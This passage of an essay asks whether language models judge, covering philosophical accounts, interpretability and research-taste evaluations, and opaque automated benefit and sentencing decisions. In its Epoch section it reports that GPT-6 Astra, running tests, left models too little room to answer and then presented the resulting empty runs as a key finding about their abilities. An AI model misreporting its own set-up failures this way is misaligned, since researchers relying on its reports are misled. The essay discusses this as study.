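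But people also judge situations they haven't lived through. A teacher who grew up in an orphanage can learn from others what a parent's illness is like and give it the right weight. Unlike the chatbot, she has had other losses to compare it with. Still, the example suggests that experience helps people notice what matters and care about it, and that testimony can partly replace experience. It is unclear whether testimony can replace it fully. We can tell that the chatbot has never had a parent without seeing inside it, so this difference does not depend on the model's opacity.

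### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, combine several of these objections with claims about how models work. They divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that a language model does something quite different at each:

1. Grounding: people start from what they see, hear and pick up from others, while a model starts from text. It may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark.
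2. Parsing: people perceive a situation with objects and intentions in it, while a program cuts a string into tokens. It might split "therapist" into "the rapist".
3. Experience: people draw on remembered events and on an early grasp of how objects and minds behave, while a model has only statistical associations between words.
4. Motivation: people have emotions and goals, while training on human ratings only adjusts a model's tendencies.
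5. Causality: people ask what caused what and what would have happened otherwise, while a model relies on correlations.
6. Metacognition: people notice that they may be wrong and can decline to judge, while a model has to produce something.
7. Value: a person's judgement expresses what she cares about, and her mistakes have consequences for her, while a model only predicts the next token.

They call the result "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that the user feels she knows something without having judged it. They say it can occur even when every answer is correct. This is a reasonable worry about the teacher, who may stop thinking about the essay once she has read a fluent reply, whether or not the chatbot judged it.

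Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe people by what they do, such as weighing values, but models by their machinery, such as computing a distribution over tokens. This comparison is uneven, because a brain described only by its machinery would not seem to weigh anything either. The paper also describes a model's writing as a random walk on a graph, in which the model moves from word to word without ever reaching a conclusion. But a person dictating a letter also moves from word to word, and the description leaves out whatever happens between the words, including the planning of rhymes that interpretability researchers have found in language models.

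Some of the seven differences concern the information the model receives. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never encountered a body. Patients would rightly be alarmed, since this doctor could not feel a lump that nobody had mentioned. But given a full written report, he might still compare one diagnosis with another, as a specialist does when another doctor emails her a case. Similarly, the colleague who never sees the student's face can still judge the late essay, though she may miss something.

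### Do models track only patterns of language?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that language models track only patterns in text and "do not track truth conditions or causal structure". They infer this largely from how models learn. The inference is weak, because the easiest way to predict a text may be to keep track of what it describes. For example, someone predicting the next line of a ship's log would do better if they worked out where the ship was.

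Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read from its internal activity which player's discs were on which squares. When they edited that activity to match a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. The network had learned to represent the state of the board from the moves alone. Othello is a simple game with exact rules, so the result shows that such training can produce an internal model of this kind, but it doesn't show how much of the real world a chatbot represents.

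Evidence about truth is more mixed. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found a pattern in language models' activity that separated true from false statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in. By changing this pattern, they could make a model treat a false statement as true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that similar detectors often failed when a statement contained "not", so the detectors were probably responding to something other than truth. Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained many of these failures a year later. They found one pattern that separated true from false statements with or without "not", and another that reversed when the statement was negative. So models represent something close to truth for simple factual statements, but nobody has shown this for a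 statement like "this is good cause".

The sixth fault line, metacognition, is also too sharply drawn. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models "lack metacognition entirely" and that "I'm not sure" is just more text. But Lindsey and colleagues, in the study that traced the Dallas question, found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that made it decline questions about people by default, and features for familiar names that suppressed them. When the researchers activated the "familiar" features for an unfamiliar name, the model stopped declining and made up a sport for the man to play. This mechanism is a crude monitor of whether a name is familiar. Its failures explain some hallucinations, but it allows a model that has to produce some output to produce "I don't know".

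The most useful recent evidence on causal reasoning comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) collected 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed while working on four research tasks. They gave a model the task, the plan for one experiment and the results of earlier ones, and asked it to predict that experiment's score. These experiments are interventions, since someone changes one thing to see how it affects another.

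The researchers divided each prediction's error by how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next in that series. If scores had moved by 2 points on average and a prediction was off by 1, the error was 0.5. Predicting that each score would match the last one gave an average error of 0.608. Random variation between runs made an error below about 0.211 impossible. Models have closed half of the gap between those two figures, which puts their error near 0.41.

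The tasks were new and unpublished, so no document contained the results. The models had therefore learned something general about how changes to an experiment affect its outcome. Knowing what tends to happen when someone intervenes is a large part of knowing causes, even if a critic can call it a correlation between kinds of change and kinds of result. Many people who cook well know little more about the chemistry than what tends to happen when they change something. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relations. Those studies are good evidence that the models' causal reasoning was fragile, but they do little to show that the models had none.

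### Work that calls for judgement

The main part of TasteVal measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, a skill researchers often call taste. The tested model could only propose experiments, while a second model, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and compared 20 models with the best expert attempt on each task.

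Models were scored on efficiency, so a model that took 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40 scored 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The tasks' designers made sure that known solutions would not carry over, so it is hard to choose experiments this well by repeating what people have written about similar ones.

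The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. None contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

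All the tasks had a clear score, unlike a decision about a late essay. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. No experts tried the harder version, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is less tidy. An October round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra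 then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published, and the models' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains.

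Low marks don't show that a model isn't judging, because it may be judging badly. New researchers also get attached to their first drafts. But GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake that Smith's theory would lead us to expect. Smith thought that judging begins with distinguishing how things look from how they are, and GPT-6 Astra did not check whether the empty answers came from the models or from its own set-up.

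But the same habit can improve when a model has more time to think. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions beforehand, along with the results that would make it abandon an experiment. Holding a belief to account in this way is at least part of what Smith wanted, though it doesn't show whether the model minded being wrong. It also fits poorly with the view that models have nowhere to test a claim, since an experiment can prove the prediction wrong.

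Tests like TasteVal are possible because experiments have outcomes, but for many judgements the only standard is what other people think. Anthropic built a test of research judgement from 92 pairs of proposals for safety studies, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time. So a model that disagreed with a fifth of the answers might have poor judgement, or it might be as good as the researchers.

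### Philosophers who think that models have beliefs

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the search for missing ingredients is a mistake. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025) they argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as ChatGPT answering a question or making a suggestion, and add everyday assumptions about how mental abilities are connected. Answering a question well usually takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and doing something deliberately involves an intention. On their view, if the chatbot suggested accepting the essay because the father was ill, it had a reason for its advice.

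They reject arguments that a model is "just" a next-token predictor, because an accurate description of a model's machinery does not rule out its having a mind. They also object to what they call games of lacks, in which a critic names something that people have and models don't, then declares it essential. They reply that in many cases some people lack it too and can still think, such as a person who has no sense of touch or has forgotten where she learned something. Their argument does not depend on whether models are conscious.

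A critic will say that the first step already assumes the conclusion. An answering machine answers the phone without knowing anything, and ELIZA asked "Who in particular are you thinking of" without wanting to find out. Cappelen and Dever can reply that ELIZA stopped making sense after a few exchanges, so it never had the connected set of abilities they describe. This is a good reply to the example, but in giving it they concede that one suitable answer is not enough, and that observers have to check how the abilities are connected before they can take the word "answered" literally.

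Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), they treat belief as requiring both inner representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They consider the main philosophical theories of representation. Depending on the theory, an inner state represents illness if it carries information about illness, if it has the right causal links to illness, if its relations to other states mirror the relations between illness and other things, or if training gave it that job. Drawing on interpretability research, they argue that language models meet key conditions of each theory. They find the evidence for stable dispositions inconclusive. A model's behaviour in a game, for example, may suggest a goal, but it's unclear whether the goal is stable enough to count as the model's own.

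Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds explain that instability differently in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They suggest that a chatbot plays a character, much as an actor does, and that beliefs belong to the character. With a different prompt, the same model would play a strict headmaster who refuses the essay. If so, the model may not be judging, just as an actor who plays a judge does not sentence anyone. But the comparison is limited, because an actor has opinions of his own, while a model may have no other self behind the part. And if the character takes account of the illness, the delay and the handbook, something has to weigh them for it.

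The evidence that language models have representations is now stronger than the evidence that they have aims. Representations may be nearly enough for judging if judging is only weighing what bears on a case, but aims matter too if it also requires commitment to the verdict. Even a model with beliefs and desires might advise the teacher out of something like habit, as a person can. Cappelen and Dever's conclusion would therefore imply only that the chatbot could have judged the essay.

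### What full access would settle

If investigators had all of a model's training data, a record of every operation it performed, and an explanation of its processing that they could understand, they could establish whether some of the proposed differences between human judgement and the model's processing are real. Other differences would remain in dispute because they depend on the model's relations with people or on what judging requires.

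| Proposed difference | What full access could show | Would it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about the world (Smith) | Whether the model checks its answers and gives way to the facts | Partly; not whether anything matters to it |
| Taking on commitments (Brandom) | Whether its stated reasons affect its later answers | No; commitments also depend on how speakers treat each other |
| One self-conscious thinker (Kant) | Whether it combines the facts and represents its own states | Partly; not whether that amounts to a self |
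| A human life (Weizenbaum) | What it learned about human life from text | No; we already know that it has not lived one |
| Grounding and parsing | What information reaches it and what it makes of it | Yes, for the information; not whether judging needs senses |
| Memory and concepts | Whether its concepts go beyond associations between words | Largely |
| Emotions and goals | Whether any inner states work as goals | Partly; not whether it feels anything |
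| Tracking causes and truth | Whether it represents them and uses them in its answers | Yes, for the answers examined |
| Noticing its own uncertainty | Whether an internal signal of doubt changes its answer | Yes |
| Values and personal stakes | Which considerations it gives weight to | Partly; not whether a mistake costs it anything |

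## Must a judgement rest on reasons that others can examine?

People can't ignore a public office's decision about them, made using a program, the way a teacher can ignore a chatbot's advice about a late essay. Many governments want to use such programs more. Lord Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, told government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* that AI could make countless public-sector tasks "better, faster and cheaper".

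Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged spine claims a sickness benefit. The benefit is for people who "cannot reasonably be expected to work", and no list of conditions settles who qualifies. On a good day she can walk 200 metres, but on about three days a week she can't get out of bed. The benefits office uses a language model to decide these claims from the documents on file. The model refuses hers, and the office sends her a letter that gives the result but no reasons.

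According to the accountability claim, this refusal is not a judgement, because nobody can examine its basis. The claimant does have a grievance, but having no good reason to accept the verdict does not mean that nobody judged her claim.

### Weizenbaum's two objections

In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) argued that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", there is no right or wrong, no question of justice and "no theory with which one can agree or disagree". He concluded that there is then no basis for challenging the machine. Berry quotes this argument in *The Limits of Computation*.

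The step about theory matters to the claimant because if an officer refuses her on the theory that anyone who can walk 200 metres can work, she can dispute that theory. Weizenbaum wrote that even huge computer systems can be comprehensible if they are "models of very robust theories". A program that calculates a pension from years of contributions is a simple example. But nobody gave the language model a theory of who can reasonably be expected to work, and if it learned one in training, the office can't tell the claimant what it is.

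The office could do a lot to answer this complaint by making a named officer responsible for the refusal and publishing the standard it applies. Those steps would not answer Weizenbaum's objection of 1976, because he objected to having a computer decide at all. He accepted by then that computers could make judicial decisions and might get some of them right, but he wrote that they "ought not be given such tasks". The complaint and Weizenbaum's objection could both hold even if the computer does judge.

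### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

When the claimant asks why the office refused her, she may want to know what caused the refusal or what justifies it. The words "walks 200 metres" in a medical report might have caused it by lowering her score. A justification might be that someone who can walk that far on most days can do a desk job, and that the rules count desk jobs as work. The cause and the justification can differ. An officer might refuse a claim because he wants to go home, even if the file contains a good reason to refuse it.

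*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines opacity by the first kind of answer. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person can't grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. On this definition, opacity comes in degrees, and more information does not always reduce it. For example, one sentence about the 200 metres would help the claimant more than a complete record of the model's operations.

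That one sentence could be what *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) calls a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. The office might write that it would have accepted the claim if the report had given a walking distance under 50 metres. The paper proposes such statements as grounds for contesting a decision without any account of the program's internal logic. If the doctor wrote 20 metres and a clerk typed 200, the claimant can correct the mistake. If the figure is right, she can argue that the office should have considered the days she spends in bed.

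A complete causal explanation of a decision may still leave it unjustified. From 2015 to 2019, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. Its program spread a person's income for a year evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. She therefore seemed to have been overpaid during the months when she had no work. The arithmetic was easy to follow, but the government later conceded that it had no legal basis for debts calculated this way.

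### Reasons written after the decision

Some philosophers conclude that people should ask for justification instead of transparency. They imagine an opaque program that makes a recommendation and a second program that produces an argument for it. The argument need not reflect how the first program reached its result. An official reads the argument, checks it against the facts and decides whether to accept the recommendation. They think this arrangement would serve every purpose for which people want transparency.

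One of their examples is a man with late-stage cancer. A program recommends palliative care over chemotherapy, partly because of his ethnicity. The recommendation is right for him, because eating with his community matters more to him than a few extra years, and chemotherapy would make those meals miserable. His ethnicity only correlates with this preference. If he learned only what had influenced the program, he might angrily reject good advice. A justification would remind him and his doctor of what they had overlooked.

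They also argue that a good record is no substitute for reasons. Suppose the benefits model is right about 99% of claims and a welfare adviser about 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree about whether someone qualifies, the probability that the model is right is

0.99 × 0.20 ÷ (0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) ≈ 0.96

An official who knew only these figures should follow the model. But if the adviser points out that the medical report on file belongs to another woman with the same name, the 96% is no longer a good guide to this claim. The claimant needs to see the reasons so that she, or someone helping her, can find such mistakes.

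The sociologist Elena Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, reaches a similar view by treating an explanation as a piece of communication. It gives the other person something new to work with, without revealing the process behind the decision, and it succeeds if that person understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate". It therefore has to answer the question the person asked. If the claimant asks why her days in bed made no difference, even an accurate general description of language models is useless to her.

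This seems right about much of what the claimant needs. In Britain, when someone appeals against the refusal of a benefit, an independent tribunal hears the evidence and decides afresh whether she is entitled to the money. To win, she needs the rule, her file and a chance to add evidence to it, but she doesn't need to know what influenced the first decision-maker, whether an officer or a program.

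Reasons written afterwards can hide unfair treatment. Suppose the model refuses people with foreign names if they can walk 100 metres, but refuses everyone else only if they can walk 300. The claimant has a foreign name, and her letter gives the 100-metre standard as the reason for refusal. That standard would be strict but defensible if the office applied it to everyone, so she could check every sentence of the letter and find nothing wrong.

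The philosophers who favour justification accept that this would be unfair. They propose auditing many decisions to see whether the justifications are consistent. They doubt that inspecting the program would help, since a program that predicts equally well for every group may still use group membership, or something correlated with it, as a predictor. But the claimant can't carry out an audit when she has only her own letter. Procedural fairness, according to Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, requires consistency and human oversight as well as a right to an explanation, and the first two depend on someone having access to more than her case.

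Knowing the cause of a decision also helps people find out whether a justification for it exists. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosing the proxies and procedures behind decisions exposes and deters bias, and lets people challenge the basis of a mistaken decision. In the case of the Australian debts, for example, once people knew that the program averaged their income, anyone who had worked for only part of the year could see what had gone wrong. A second program that wrote a persuasive letter about each debt would have made the mistake harder to find.

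A language model's stated reasons often leave out what influenced its verdict, so the office should treat them as an argument to check. An officer's reasons also serve to hold that officer to the same standard later, as Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*.

### What the office owes the claimant

Even if the refusal is correct, the office may have wronged the claimant in the way it reached that decision. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern evidence, and the paper discusses accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and evidence that it is morally wrong to use. For example, the office should not overlook a hospital letter about the claimant's days in bed, and it arguably should not hold her brother's criminal record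 against her even if that improved its predictions. Other duties are practical and concern how the decision-maker gets from the evidence to a decision.

This helps explain what is wrong with opacity. The model may have given the hospital letter the right weight, but if the office cannot tell whether it did, the office has little basis for saying that it considered her evidence. Grant and colleagues think that using automated systems violates these duties only sometimes, and that a violation is a strong reason against using an opaque system. An officer who never opens the hospital letter fails in the same duty, so their approach does not depend on a double standard for people and machines.

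The duties fall on the office, so the claimant can complain that the office did not consider her properly, whether or not the model did. If the office had tested the model on thousands of claims and found that it reliably took account of letters like hers, the office would have gone some way towards fulfilling its duties, even if it could not trace any individual decision.

Many institutions try to solve the problem by having a person make the final decision. The best-known legal case involves Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin to six years in prison and five years of supervision for offences connected with a 2013 drive-by shooting. The judge referred to risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are a trade secret. Loomis appealed, partly because he couldn't check how the program had assessed him. The state's supreme court rejected the appeal because outside studies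 had tested the scores, Loomis could see his own answers to the questionnaire, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence and was free to disagree with the program.

*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) criticises this reliance on human supervision, because a person can't give a prediction the right weight without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose an officer receives a score of 3 out of 10 for the claimant's level of need and then reads the hospital letter. She should raise the score if the model had no access to the letter, but if the model has already taken it into account, raising the score would count the same evidence twice. Even a conscientious officer would not know which is the case.

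Here opacity does damage the officer's judgement, because she may weigh everything she can see and still be unable to weigh the score. A model that produces written reasons is more useful to her than one that produces only a number, if she can check those reasons against the file.

### Why a person should decide

Suppose the office solved all these problems and its model always reached the verdict that human experts would have reached. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that when the stakes are high, someone must still endorse the verdict for this particular person, knowing what it will do to her life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight and connects it with Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the respect that people deserve simply because they are moral agents. A judge who only reports a program's result does not show the defendant this respect, even if the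 sentence is right.

Susienka's examples are mainly judges and doctors, whose roles give them duties to particular people. A benefits officer arguably has such duties too. Susienka also thinks that handing over these decisions harms the people who do it. An officer who must tell a sick woman that she will get no money may start to wonder whether the rule is good. If a program tells her instead, no officer has that experience, and the rule is less likely to change.

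Susienka would not be satisfied if an officer merely signed the model's decisions. She expects officers to be reluctant to overrule the program, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's description of such people as "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

Susienka also objects that AI relies on statistics about other people, while each person deserves a judgement about her own case. This objection applies better to a risk score based on someone's postcode than to a language model that reads the claimant's medical file. *Supervising Automated Decisions* gives a good reply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors gave priority to people with certain conditions because of statistics about others with those conditions. Treating someone as an individual means considering the relevant facts about her, and we can do that while also learning from facts about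 other people.

Susienka believes that AI can't make genuine moral judgements because it lacks self-consciousness, emotion and a share in human vulnerability. But her argument that a human should decide doesn't depend entirely on this. She adds that even an AI that could bear the moral weight would lack the relationships that give people duties to one another. Similarly, a passer-by who read the claimant's file might judge it very well but lack the relationship that would make him owe her a decision.

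She claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and would let the public decide which. She accepts that people who have faced prejudice from officials may prefer a machine. A claimant might also reasonably prefer an accurate answer from a machine tomorrow to a human one in eight months. A human decision has little of the value that Susienka describes if the officer handles sixty claims a day and barely reads them.

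### Anthropic's case for judgement over rules

Relying on judgement may mean giving up some transparency, so opacity may not always be a defect that a better office would remove. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, compares giving a model clear rules with cultivating its judgement. People can know in advance what a rule requires and can easily see when a model breaks it, and rules make the model harder to manipulate. But rules don't cover every situation. Good judgement can adapt to new ones, "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

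Anthropic generally chooses judgement, partly because people trust experienced professionals to do more than follow checklists. Askell and colleagues also worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the people it talks to.

The benefits office faces the same choice. If it refused everyone who could walk 200 metres, the claimant could predict the result and easily check whether the office had followed its rule, but the rule would ignore the days when she can't get up. An officer who asks whether she can "reasonably be expected to work" can consider those days, but two careful officers may then disagree, and neither can prove the other wrong. If judgement normally has this drawback, a verdict that is hard to predict or check may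 still have been reached by judgement.

Opacity is no sign that somebody judged, either. The opacity that Anthropic accepts as a drawback is also different from the difficulty of tracing what happens inside a model. Developers could train a large network to apply the 200-metre rule without exception. Its decisions would be predictable, but its billions of weights would still be hard to read.

Anthropic's argument may even favour firm rules for the benefits office. Askell and colleagues think rules make most sense when mistakes are serious enough to make predictability critical, and someone wrongly refused benefits can lose her home. The office might let the model weigh the evidence but forbid it to refuse any claim without naming the documents it relied on.

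A developer's aim is very weak evidence of what its model does. Askell and colleagues concede in their preface that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it is a little more than a statement of hope, but training on a description of good judgement could also teach a model merely to write like someone who has it. The office would learn far more by changing the facts of claims and seeing whether the verdicts change as they should. Publishing the aim does give outsiders a standard by which to criticise the company.

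The document also distinguishes exercising judgement from having final authority. Anthropic wants Claude to weigh considerations for itself, but not to undermine the people whose role is to stop or correct it, even when it is confident in its reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason is that imperfect training may have given Claude mistaken views or harmful values.

### Whether the claimant has to accept the verdict

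A verdict has authority over someone if she ought to accept it even if she would have decided differently, as footballers ought to accept a referee's decision. The claimant has a strong case that the unexplained refusal has no such authority over her. If the accountability claim is true, the refusal is not even a judgement.

Juries are a counterexample to the claim that a judgement must rest on reasons that others can examine. In England and the United States, criminal juries normally give no reasons for their verdicts, and English law largely forbids jurors to reveal their discussions. This doesn't show that the jurors failed to weigh the evidence. Their verdict also has authority, because both sides presented their evidence in open court, a judge explained the law, and the defendant can appeal. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that jurors need not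 give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand the verdict from the rest of the procedure. The claimant had no such procedure, and she doesn't know what evidence the model received or what standard it applied.

A decision can also have reasons that others can examine and still not be a judgement. A pension program can apply a published formula that everyone can examine, but nobody would say that it judges. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) suggests treating the justification of a language model's moral decisions as a standard of performance that the public can assess, while assuming that the model has no real moral understanding. Even if he is wrong about the model's understanding, his proposal is coherent, which it would not be if having reasons that others can examine were the same as judging.

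The accountability claim is more plausible on the stricter definition of judgement, which, like Brandom's account, requires someone to be committed to the verdict and answer for it. If nobody answers for the refusal, it isn't a judgement in that sense. The office could fix this by making an officer defend the refusal, without making the model any easier to understand. The refusal would then be the officer's judgement if she had considered the claim herself.

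A decision may therefore be a judgement even if others can't examine the reasons for it. But the evidence that it is one is then weaker, and the claimant has no good reason to defer to the result unless something like a jury trial or a full appeal makes up for this.

Insisting that nobody judged her case could even hurt the claimant. Huggins (2021) points out that courts have treated a human mental process as a criterion for a valid decision, although many automated decisions involve little or no human input. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court considered a computer-generated letter in which the tax office appeared to waive some of the interest a man owed if he paid a lump sum. After he paid, the tax office said that it had never decided to waive the interest. The court agreed by two judges to one, because no official had gone through the mental process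 of deciding. A benefits office could use the same argument to say that the claimant had no refusal to appeal against.

Some Australian laws avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as the official's own. Under such a law, the claimant can appeal and make the office defend the refusal without first proving that the model judged her claim.
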